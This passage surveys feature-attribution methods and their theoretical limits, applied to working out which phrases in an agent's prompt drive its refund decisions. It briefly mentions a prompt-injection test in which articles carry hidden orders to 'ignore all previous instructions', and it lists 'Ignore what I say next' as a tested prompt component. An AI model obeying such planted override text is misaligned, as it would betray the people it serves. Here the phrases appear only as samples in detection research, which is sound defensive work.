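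The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom, with the scores summing to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over a baseline, the reference inputs that stand in for absent features. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP with the marginal rule has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural network's rate of change along a path from the baseline to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional rule but do not prove one.

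They assume that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range in question, such as limits below 45 or above 55 dollars. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

The core of the proof is short. Consider a model that ignores every feature except one. Linearity lets us treat that feature's function as the whole model, and completeness then fixes its score:

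$$\phi = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The first term is the output at the current value, and the second is an average that includes values far away. Changing the model only outside the range can move the average, and therefore the score, to any number without affecting the behaviour inside the range, so any local behaviour can occur with any score.

Suppose four agents all have a refund probability of 0.5 at a limit of 50 dollars, and the baseline spreads the limit evenly between 0 and 100 dollars:

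| Refund probability as the limit goes from 45 to 55 | Average at all other limits | Overall average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Falls from 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Rises from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.77 | −0.27 |
| Falls from 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.77 | −0.27 |

A score of 0.27 correctly shows that a limit of 50 produces more refunds than the average limit does, but it doesn't show whether a limit of 55 would produce more than 50 does.

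Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any rule that uses a score to guess whether a model is rising or falling. The rule's worst-case probability of being right about rising models and its worst-case probability of being right about falling ones add up to at most 1. A coin toss already reaches that limit, with 0.5 for each.

Bilodeau and colleagues also look at an average case, to answer the objections that nobody deals with the worst case and that any summary of a model will be the same for some pair of different models. They use the formula $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines with a mean of zero and an average $x^n$ between 0.5 and 1, the score at $x=1$ has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. For example, $2x^2-x$ is rising at $x=1$, with a slope of 3, but if the baseline inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75,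 the average output is 1.5 and the score is $1-1.5=-0.5$.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of five data tables and three image collections. They tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the scores could identify the features to which the output was sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients (the output's rate of change at the input itself) did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. Both tests involved small changes, up to 10 percent of a feature's range, which favours methods that use only nearby inputs. The results therefore count against using SHAP to predict the effects of small changes, which is only one of its uses, though a common one. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials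 that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

For prompts, the theorem's relevance depends on whether the manager wants to delete a phrase or reword it. The theorem needs features with more than a few possible values, and a phrase that is either present or deleted has only two. If that phrase is the only feature, its Shapley value is exactly the effect of deleting it. This value doesn't measure the effect of rewording the phrase, because deleting the definition of a small order, for example, compares a limit of 50 dollars with no stated limit, not with a limit of 55.

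Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. They prove that this works for detecting sensitivity if the output can't change faster than the input. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether a 5 percent change in a feature can move the output by 1 percent. For one feature, their formula gives a 92 percent chance of detection with five random queries and no false alarms. For ten features that vary together, it takes roughly 20,000 queries. The manager's question takes much less computation to answer because it involves only one alternative. The analyst can replace 50 with 55 and run the agent enough times to compare the refund rates.

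Other researchers have responded by giving up the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a motivation and describes an attribution method for large models. The method's scores need not add up to the prediction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't guarantee that it works. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME or plain gradients either, and they failed on the images.

### A score of zero for the feature that decides

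*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews examples with binary features in which a feature that determines the prediction gets a score of zero, while a feature that has no effect on it gets a positive score.

They define relevance by logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set from which nothing can be removed. Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features:

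| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the first row. Fixing $x_1=1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. Let the value of a coalition be the average output over all rows that match the first row on the coalition's features, with every row equally likely. The features are then independent, so the marginal and conditional rules give the same values. The average is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed, 1.25 with $x_2$ fixed and 1 with both fixed.

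When $x_1$ joins first it adds 0.25, and when it joins second it subtracts 0.25, so its score is 0. When $x_2$ joins first it adds 0.5, and when it joins second it adds nothing, so its score is 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in models with continuous inputs and outputs, including models without sudden jumps.

A defender of SHAP could interpret the score for $x_2$ differently, since someone who doesn't know $x_1$ should raise their estimate of the output on learning that $x_2=1$. The zero for $x_1$ is harder to defend, because switching $x_1$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 1.5. The score is zero because two real effects cancel.

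In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) find a related problem. Their example is a model that uses features 1 and 2 when a switch is off, and features 3 and 4 when it is on. When the switch is off, features 3 and 4 don't affect the prediction, but they generally still get nonzero Shapley scores, even if the features are independent and the scores are computed exactly. If the switch is on half the time, feature 3 gets a quarter of the score it would get in a model that always used it. This is because feature 3 is added before the switch in half of the orders, and in those orders the score averages over cases where the switch is on half the time. They report that LIME has the same weakness.

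As a remedy, Amoukou and Brunel group cases in which the features have similar importance, then measure how much worse predictions in each group become when a model is trained without a given feature. The method needs known outcomes and a new model for each omitted feature, so it suits data tables better than prompts.

The same cancellation can occur in a prompt when one instruction overrides another. In the earlier experiment, the refund probability was 0.1 with no phrases and 0.4 with the permission B ("you may refund small orders") alone. Suppose the shop adds a phrase D, "for refunds, follow only the returns policy", and the probability is then 0.25 whether or not B is present. D raises the probability by 0.15 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.15 when it is added after B, so its score is 0. B's score is 0.15. Deleting D would raise the refund probability to 0.4, while deleting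 B would change nothing. A manager reading these scores would keep B and might delete D as useless.

Létoffé and colleagues propose a different value function. A coalition is worth 1 if fixing its members guarantees the prediction, within a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. They then compute Shapley values as usual. In their two-feature example, the scores become 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. They also prove that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

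With a tolerance of 0.05, the same rule gives D a score of 1 and B a score of 0, which is what the manager needed to know. But the scores no longer show the size or even the direction of an effect. In the original prompt, the refund probability reached 0.9 only with both A ("keep customers happy") and B. Each would score 0.5, although B alone raises the probability three times as much as A alone.

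For complex models, the guarantee is also too hard to check over all possible inputs. The group's software, nuSHAP, checks it on a sample instead, so a set of features can pass simply because the sample contains no exception.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features under nuSHAP and SHAP on ten data tables and a collection of handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a small data set on iris flowers. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which fits the result for the digits but hardly the one for the irises. Low overlap is also expected when two scores measure different things, and it counts against SHAP only where the user wanted to know about logical relevance. Their call to reassess the most important findings based on SHAP is reasonable where researchers read a score of zero as "no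 effect", but their experiments don't show how many researchers did.

### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

The examples so far involve one model at a time. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens to a ranking of features when someone trains the model again. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many cases, and consider three properties:

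- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (For Bilodeau and colleagues, "complete" meant that the scores add up.)

They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if some features are collinear (strongly correlated) and different training runs can rank those features in opposite orders.

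The proof is short. Suppose one trained model gives feature $j$ more importance than feature $k$, and another gives $k$ more than $j$. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, $j$ also ranks above $k$ for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model has to put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction.

The argument depends mostly on whether training produces both orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does when the data treat two features alike and the training method uses randomness without favouring either. Each order should then occur half the time. In a well-known breast cancer data set, the measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 retrained tree ensembles, their order had a flip rate of 48 percent, close to the maximum of 50. Each model used a different split of the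 data into training and test cases, which added to the instability. With a fixed test set, the share of unstable feature pairs across the whole data set fell from 37 to 23 percent.

Two features can be highly correlated and still have a stable importance ranking. In loan data from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important and their order never became unstable. Switching to conditional scores does not fix an unstable ranking when two features have equal effects and symmetrical places in the causal graph.

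Caraker and colleagues verified 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The core result assumes only that models with opposite orders exist. The wider theory uses 16 axioms, and checking it exposed two contradictions in an early version of them. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms hold for real training. One axiom makes a feature's importance proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, but in the team's tests the ratio varied by about 35 percent for the simplest trees and 66 percent for deeper ones.

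To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 tree ensembles on each of 77 public data sets and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 data sets, or 68 percent, at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10 percent. The share was 35 percent for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is near the threshold. But the survey can also wrongly count pairs whose true flip rate is below the threshold. By their own figures, a pair with a true flip rate of 5 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold by luck, and a single pair is enough for a data set to count. With 50 such pairs, at least one would cross it 98 percent of the time if the pairs were independent. This could explain part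 of the gap between small and large data sets. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common in benchmark data, but not that 68 percent of published rankings are wrong.

These limits can affect individuals. In a simulation of a lender with correlated income features, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and looked up the main reason for each rejection. For 43 percent of rejected applicants, the main reason differed between models.

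The proposed remedy, DASH, trains 25 or more models with different random seeds and averages their importance scores. This changes the explanation but not the model in use. Two equally important features end up with nearly equal averages, and the analyst reports a tie if a significance test can't separate them. The method gives up completeness to gain stability. On one artificial dataset, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent.

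Some pairs need many more models. To keep the flip rate at 5 percent, the number required is about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap in average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two features from one model to the next. If the gap is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. For the two breast cancer measurements the gap is about 0.15 of $\sigma$, and the formula gives about 120. Their order still flipped 30 percent of the time with averages of 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no flips at 50, but they had only 50 models to average.

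If the analyst runs the same coalitions through the same refund agent again, the scores will differ only by sampling noise. Caraker and colleagues say that the theorem describes a set of comparable models, not a single deployed one, so it doesn't make the scores of one fixed language model unstable. Their closest test to language models used five fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a small model from 2019. They ranked words by attention, a measure of how strongly the model's internal layers use each word, and found that 14.5 percent of neighbouring pairs were unstable. They treat this result as preliminary because attention weights are not SHAP values.

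The theorem does apply to surrogates learned from logs. In the shop that always used A and B together, a tree ensemble fitted to the logs could give most of the credit to either phrase, depending on the random seed. Averaging over 25 surrogates would produce a near tie, but it would reflect the logs, not the agent. Retraining also can't reveal what a different set of logs would have shown, which matters when an agent's logs are small.

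### When the scores can still be trusted

These theorems show that scores can fail, but not how often they do. Bilodeau and colleagues note that every method they tested recovers a linear model's behaviour correctly. Prompts have a similar safe case, in which each phrase is either present or deleted and has the same effect on the chosen scale whichever other phrases are present. Each phrase's Shapley value then equals the effect of deleting it, and the override by D could not happen. The analyst can look for exceptions by deleting a phrase from several versions of the prompt and comparing the changes.

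Most available measurements of how often attribution scores mislead come from data tables and images, where the features are columns or pixels. They don't show how often phrases in a real prompt override or reinforce one another, which would take experiments on language models to find out.

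## Experiments that remove parts of the prompt

The theorems don't show how attribution scores behave on real prompts. Several groups have tested this by running language models on many altered versions of the same prompt, using similar procedures.

### The procedure

Suppose the refund agent's prompt has grown to ten phrases, which makes 1,024 possible combinations. An analyst can estimate a score for every phrase from a fraction of them:

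1. Split the prompt into units. Here each phrase is a unit, but words, sentences or whole documents also work.
2. Draw a random mask, a row of ten zeros and ones with one entry per phrase. The simplest way is to toss a coin for each phrase.
3. Delete the phrases marked zero, or put a placeholder in their place, and run the agent on the result.
4. Turn the output into a number, such as the log-odds of a refund.
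5. Repeat with new masks, then fit a surrogate with a constant and one coefficient per phrase. The coefficients are the scores.
6. Draw some fresh masks, run the agent on those too, and compare the results with the surrogate's predictions.

The scores are causal because coin tosses decide which phrases each run includes. In the shop's logs, the choice of phrases may depend on the store, the customer or the other phrases. A coin toss does not depend on any of these, so a systematic difference between runs with a phrase and runs without it must come from the phrase. This conclusion holds only for the model, prompt wording and method of removing text used in the experiment, and it does not identify the reason for the difference inside the model.

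The check on fresh masks matters because fitting software returns ten coefficients however badly the formula fits.

### ContextCite and TokenSHAP

Cohen-Wang and colleagues built ContextCite for prompts that contain long documents. It takes an article, a question and the model's answer, and scores each sentence of the article for its effect on one statement in the answer. Each mask drops about half of the sentences. The surrogate is a LASSO regression, whose penalty sets small coefficients to exactly zero.

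The LASSO penalty keeps the number of runs low. Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as it has coefficients. But a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and if $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs LASSO needs grows in proportion to $k\log d$. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. They added up the scores of the sentences that each new mask kept, and checked whether these totals ranked the masks in the same order as the actual probabilities of the answer. They also deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarization datasets, with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores and several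 methods that do not remove text. One of these methods, which used the model's attention weights, came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

A more practical test of ContextCite used articles with hidden instructions, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. When the hidden text changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95 percent of the time. Some of the test sets were small (one had twenty handwritten cases), but the test is fair because the experimenters knew which sentence had caused the change.

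A low score is harder to interpret. If three sentences contain the same fact, deleting one changes little while another remains. If the model already knows the fact from its training, a sentence stating it may get a low score even though it supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also describe an answer that gives a man's birth year and then his age. ContextCite scores the age with the birth year already in place, so the model can calculate the age from its own answer, and the article's sentence about his birth gets a low score.

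ContextCite needs the model's probabilities, but *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores the tokens of a prompt using only the model's replies. It deletes tokens, runs the model and measures how many words the new reply shares with the original, giving rare words more weight. A token's score is the average similarity over the prompts that include it, minus the average over those that don't.

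The TokenSHAP paper tested its method by inserting random words into prompts and comparing their scores with those of the real words. The real words scored higher by 0.033 on average. The gap was 0.019 when a language model rated the words and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should produce no gap in the long run, so 0.017 gives a rough idea of the noise in this test, and TokenSHAP's result is only about twice as large.

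### Equal weight for every coalition

Despite its name, TokenSHAP does not calculate a Shapley value. If the sample includes every coalition, the difference between its two averages is

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

which is the Banzhaf value. (Horovicz and Goldshmidt always include the prompts that lack exactly one token. With only those prompts, the method ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does.)

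A regression on prompts whose phrases are kept or removed by coin toss also estimates the Banzhaf value. In the full set of combinations, each phrase is present in half of the prompts, and every other phrase is equally common in the half with it and the half without it. The phrase's coefficient therefore equals the difference between the two halves' averages. ContextCite's scores also approximate Banzhaf values, except that the LASSO penalty shrinks them.

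The Shapley value gives each size of coalition the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives each coalition the same weight. Most coalitions are of middling size, so the difference is large. With ten phrases, the nine others can form 512 coalitions:

| Other phrases present | Number of coalitions | Banzhaf weight | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 9 | 2 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 1 or 8 | 18 | 3.5% | 20% |
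| 2 or 7 | 72 | 14.1% | 20% |
| 3 or 6 | 168 | 32.8% | 20% |
| 4 or 5 | 252 | 49.2% | 20% |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree when the phrases have separate effects that add up. Suppose instead that three phrases raise the refund probability by 0.8, but only when all three are present. Each phrase gets a Shapley value of about 0.27, and the three scores add up to 0.8. Each phrase changes the probability in only one of the four coalitions of the other two, so its Banzhaf value is 0.8/4 = 0.2, and the three scores add up to 0.6.

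Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two weightings by also fitting their surrogate with KernelSHAP's weights. With equal weights, they found sentences whose removal had a larger effect, especially when there were few runs. That is a good practical reason to use equal weights for ranking sentences, but it doesn't make the surrogate accurate for the full prompt. In the original refund example, the best equal-weight formula is 0 + 0.3A + 0.5B. It explains 89 percent of the variance across the four combinations of A and B, but it is off by 0.1 on each, including the full and empty prompts, which KernelSHAP would fit exactly.

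### 8,192 prompts for "3+2="

In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026), Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner tested every combination of prompt components instead of a sample. Each prompt began with one of seven short instructions or none, followed by any selection from ten worked examples, five correct and five wrong, and ended with "3+2=". They gave all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts to two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

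For each prompt, they recorded the probability that the next token was "5" and divided it by the probability after "3+2=" alone, which was 0.38 for Mistral and 0.22 for GPT-OSS. A score of 2 therefore means that the added text doubled the probability. They then fitted a regression with one coefficient for each of the 17 texts. These are some of the coefficients:

| Text added before "3+2=" | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
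|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | 0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | 0.069 | −2.929 |
| "To do addition, add the two numbers." | 0.176 | 0.130 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | 0.134 | 0.069 |
| A single underscore | −0.020 | −0.231 |
| "2+3=5" | 0.228 | 0.127 |
| "1+3=2" | −0.450 | −0.745 |
| "2+2=3" | −0.586 | −0.144 |

All five wrong examples lowered both models' scores. The effects of the instructions varied more. The false rule for addition raised both scores slightly, while the sentence about a maths expert barely changed Mistral's score and greatly lowered GPT-OSS's.

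Because the design is balanced, that coefficient of −3.057 is the average difference between including the sentence and giving no instruction, over all 1,024 selections of examples. The published coefficients imply that the average probability of GPT-OSS starting its reply with "5" is about 0.71 without an instruction and about 0.04 with this sentence. The sentence clearly caused the drop, but it may not have made the model worse at arithmetic. Only the first token counts, so a reply that begins "The answer is 5" scores almost as badly as a wrong one. A conversational instruction could easily lead to such replies, and "Ignore what I say next" had nearly the same effect. Settling the matter would require reading the model's complete replies.

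The regressions had an adjusted R-squared (the share of variance explained, corrected for the number of coefficients) of 0.72 for Mistral and 0.76 for GPT-OSS. Adding terms for joint effects among the examples raised these figures to 0.85 and 0.80. Overfitting is not a concern in the simpler models, because they have so few coefficients and so many prompts. But they fit badly at an important point, the prompt "3+2=" alone. The constant should equal that prompt's score, which is 1 by definition, but the fitted constants are 1.604 and 3.324. The fit weights all 8,192 prompts equally, so this one has hardly any influence on it.

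This error affects one of the conclusions. Lauziere and colleagues add up the coefficients and infer that the added texts hindered both models more than they helped. But GPT-OSS's average score over all prompts was 2.36, so the added text more than doubled the probability of "5" on average. The texts seem to hinder the model only when compared with the inflated constant.

The p-values also need to be interpreted carefully. Lauziere and colleagues ran every possible prompt and read the probabilities directly, so the surrogate's errors come from joint effects that the formula leaves out, not from sampling noise. They tested only one sum, and a tiny p-value does not mean that a coefficient would stay the same for another, such as "4+1=".

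To validate the regression, they compared its coefficients with Shapley values for the same texts and found correlations of 0.969 for Mistral and 0.997 for GPT-OSS. Both sets of scores average the same results with different weights, so the high correlations show that the choice of weights made little difference here, but they aren't independent evidence that the scores are right. For GPT-OSS, the two coefficients near −3 are so much larger in magnitude than the rest that they would push the correlation towards 1. The printed formula for the Shapley values also appears to have its weights inverted, so the comparison is informative only if the software used the correct ones.

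### Units, gaps and scores

Smaller units give a more detailed explanation, but they need more runs and make the surrogate harder to fit. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words instead of sentences, the surrogate predicted the results of new masks less accurately. The researchers suggest that an answer depends on more words than sentences, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

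*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by working from large units to small ones. Its method, MExGen, scores whole sentences, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores again. It uses five or ten runs per unit, whereas LIME by default uses thousands regardless of the number of units. MExGen also removes only a few units at a time, so its altered prompts stay close to the original, while coin-toss masks remove about half of the text. MExGen is therefore better for planning small edits, and coin-toss masks are better when the prompt may be cut heavily.

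The simplest way to remove a unit is to delete it, but this can change the meaning of what remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text mentions John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the analyst deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" now refers to John. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling the gaps with plausible words from BERT, an older language model, and found no measurable benefit over leaving them empty.

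The choice of scoring rule for the output makes a larger difference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the log-probability of the original response with five scores that use only the text of the new response, most of them measures of similarity. For each pair of scoring rules, they calculated the rank correlation between the resulting attributions. In two of their experiments, on news summaries and on short answers to questions, the text-only rules had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, but only 0.43 to 0.58 with the log-probability rule. Switching from log-probability to text similarity may therefore noticeably change the ranking of the same phrases for the same response.

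They recommend log-probabilities where the model provides them. They suggest BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, as the closest text-only substitute. It should handle paraphrases better than the word-overlap measure in TokenSHAP. For example, "Your refund is on its way" and "We have returned the money" express the same decision but share no words. For the refund agent, recording whether it issued a refund would be simpler still.

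Monteiro Paes and colleagues then deleted the highest-ranked parts of each text, up to a fifth of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed. On news summaries by Llama-3-8B, MExGen's versions of LIME and SHAP scored 22.4 and 22.2 (higher is better), and leave-one-out scored 22.1. A method from the SHAP software library scored 20.2 with at least as many runs. Leave-one-out was also close to the best in most of their other tests, so an analyst who only wants to know which phrases matter most may not need a more elaborate method. However, this test evaluates the order of the scores, and their sizes can be wrong even when the order is correct.

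They also asked models to rank the parts of a text by importance for their own summaries. For Granite-3.3-8B on one set of news articles, the model's own ranking scored 9.5, compared with about 19 for MExGen with log-probabilities. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on another set, MExGen's method of removing text and running the model again still gave the better ranking, but only by 14.1 to 13.5.

### Random outputs and the number of runs

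Many models return only text, and the same prompt can produce different replies. Naudot and colleagues tested how this affects attribution scores by giving GPT-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asking for the most likely disease. Each symptom was a feature. They compared several methods that need less computation with a full Shapley calculation that reruns the model every time it needs a coalition's value.

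With ten symptoms, the full calculation takes 10,240 model calls. Storing and reusing each coalition's result cuts this to 1,024. A sliding window varies only three neighbouring symptoms at a time and keeps the others present. It takes about 64 calls, but its scores may not add up to the total. Leave-one-out takes 11 calls.

The stored-result version agreed most consistently with the full calculation, followed by the sliding window and then leave-one-out. The full calculation is itself noisy, so this comparison measures how well one noisy estimate reproduces another. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing a single reply per coalition can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several replies per coalition reduces the noise.

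When runs are limited, it is usually better to spend them on new masks than on repeats of old ones. Suppose the refund agent either issues a refund or doesn't, and the analyst can afford 400 runs for ten phrases. With a new coin-toss mask for every run, each phrase is present in about 200 runs and absent in about 200. The standard error of each phrase's score is then at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{200}+\frac{0.25}{200}}=0.05.$$

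Each of the 400 runs helps estimate the effects of all ten phrases. Leave-one-out would split the runs among 11 prompts, about 36 each, and its standard errors could reach 0.12. But the smaller error is for a different quantity, the average effect over prompts that lack about half of their phrases. To learn the effect of deleting one particular phrase, the manager's best plan is to split all 400 runs between the prompts with and without it, which also gives a standard error of at most 0.05.

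For long documents, even leave-one-out is slow, because it takes one pass through the model for every sentence. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts. When only the fifth sentence is deleted, the first four are unchanged, so the computer can reuse their stored intermediate results. This halves the work without changing the scores. Another shortcut is to delete whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. In the paper's data, the effect of deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate effects.

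The largest speedup comes from using a smaller model of the same family in place of the large one. With all the shortcuts combined, leave-one-out can run more than 300 times faster, and attributing a response takes a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. But the scores then describe the smaller model, and apply to the larger one only to the extent that the two respond alike. It is safer to use the small model to discard unimportant sentences and the large one to score the rest. When the small model discarded half of the text, 90 percent of the important parts remained.

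### Token noise

The experiments so far treat the rest of the prompt as neutral background. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests that assumption for language models that stand in for customers in market research. In the main example, a model chooses between flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes two. Mohammadi reads the probability of "A" directly from the model, so none of the following differences come from sampling.

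Adding four invisible characters after the question raised one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. For another model, adding five blank lines lowered it from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi calls this sensitivity to irrelevant details "token noise". Running the same prompt many times can't reveal it, because it appears only when the text changes.

To measure its size, Mohammadi wrote ten small edits that leave the question's meaning intact, such as "Option" for "Flight" or a semicolon for a comma. An eleventh edit changed the price of flight A by $150. Running all 2,048 combinations on four open models gave exact Shapley values. For two of the models, the ten small edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. For the other two, the price change received more credit on three-quarters of the questions. These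 totals ignore the direction of each effect, so ten small effects that partly cancel can still produce a large total, although swapping a comma for a semicolon should receive no credit.

A second experiment divided the whole flight question into 49 pieces, mostly single words, and replaced removed words with underscores. Estimating the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders took up to 50,000 prompts per question. For the model Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together received only 11.2 percent of the credit. The letter "B" in the instruction to answer with A or B received the largest single score.

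Whenever one flight was plainly better, all four models chose it with a probability above 0.9, so the low share doesn't mean that the prices hardly affect the choice. The share is low partly because only four of the 49 pieces are prices or times, and equal credit for every piece would give them just 8.2 percent. Shapley values also average over prompts made up mostly of underscores, where a lone price means little. For example, the "$350" had a Shapley value of −0.03 in log-odds, but removing it from the complete question changed the log-odds by 1.50.

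The share also depends on how the analyst divides the text. For another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share was 19.1 percent with 49 pieces. It rose to 40.8 percent when Mohammadi grouped the words into ten spans, and to 64.7 percent when everything except the four prices and times became a single piece. Changing the placeholder or the scale of the score mattered much less, with medians between 16.4 and 24.6 percent. A statement such as "the product details received a fifth of the credit" is therefore incomplete without the list of pieces. Along with each piece's Shapley value, which is an average, Mohammadi reports the piece's effect when added alone and when removed from the full prompt, so readers can see how much that effect varies.

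The wording of the rest of the prompt can even reverse the direction of an effect. Placing "only" before "$200" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then repeated the test in all 1,024 versions of the question that the ten harmless edits can produce. Adding "only" raised the probability in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. The original result was a causal effect, but only for that exact text. Before telling the manager that "keep customers happy" leads to more refunds, the refund analyst would be wise to reword the rest of the prompt in several ways and remove the phrase from each version.

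## Experiments on phrases that act together

In Mohammadi's flight question, the word "only" made the model more likely to choose the cheaper flight in some versions and less likely in others, depending on the surrounding words. A single score averages over such differences. Even in the refund example, the scores of 0.3 for phrase A ("keep customers happy") and 0.5 for phrase B (the refund permission) are averages of this kind.

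Suppose a second agent's refund probability is exactly the additive surrogate, 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.5B. It has the same Shapley values as the original agent, 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, but removing A lowers its refund probability by 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the original. A manager who sees only the scores can't tell which agent the shop is running.

### Harsanyi dividends

As the derivation of its scores showed, the original agent's rise of 0.8 has three parts: 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for having both. These parts are called Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi, or Möbius coefficients. The dividend of a set of features is whatever its value contains beyond the empty prompt's value and the dividends of all smaller sets inside it. For a non-empty set $T$,

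$$m(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S).$$

For A and B together, this gives 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.4. For the second agent it gives zero.

The dividends separate effects of a phrase that its Shapley value combines into one number. Adding the phrase to an empty prompt contributes only its own dividend, while deleting it from the full prompt removes the dividend of every set that includes it. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the phrases in its set.

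The drawback is that ten phrases have 1,023 dividends, compared with only ten scores. Dividends of large sets are also noisy, because calculating the dividend of $k$ phrases means adding and subtracting $2^k$ measured values. If each refund rate has an independent standard error of 0.05, the dividend's standard error is 0.1 for a pair and 0.28 for a set of five.

### Redundant phrases

Suppose the shop's prompt states the refund instruction twice, once at the top and once at the bottom, and either copy is enough to raise the refund probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Whichever copy joins first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.4. Two very different agents would produce the same scores:

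| How the two phrases act | Neither | One alone | Both | Score of each | Cost of removing one | Joint dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Both are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Leave-one-out scores are also misleading here, because they are zero for both redundant copies. A manager might delete both as useless and see refunds fall by 0.8. ContextCite gives low scores to sentences that repeat a fact for the same reason. This can happen even if the copies aren't correlated in any data, because the overlap is in how the agent responds to them.

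For pairs, a negative dividend means the phrases overlap, and a positive one means they reinforce each other. The signs are harder to read for larger sets. With three copies of the instruction, each copy has a dividend of 0.8, each pair has −0.8, and the three together have +0.8. This last dividend is positive even though the third copy adds nothing to the other two, because it corrects for overlap that the pairs subtracted too many times.

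### Searching long prompts for interactions

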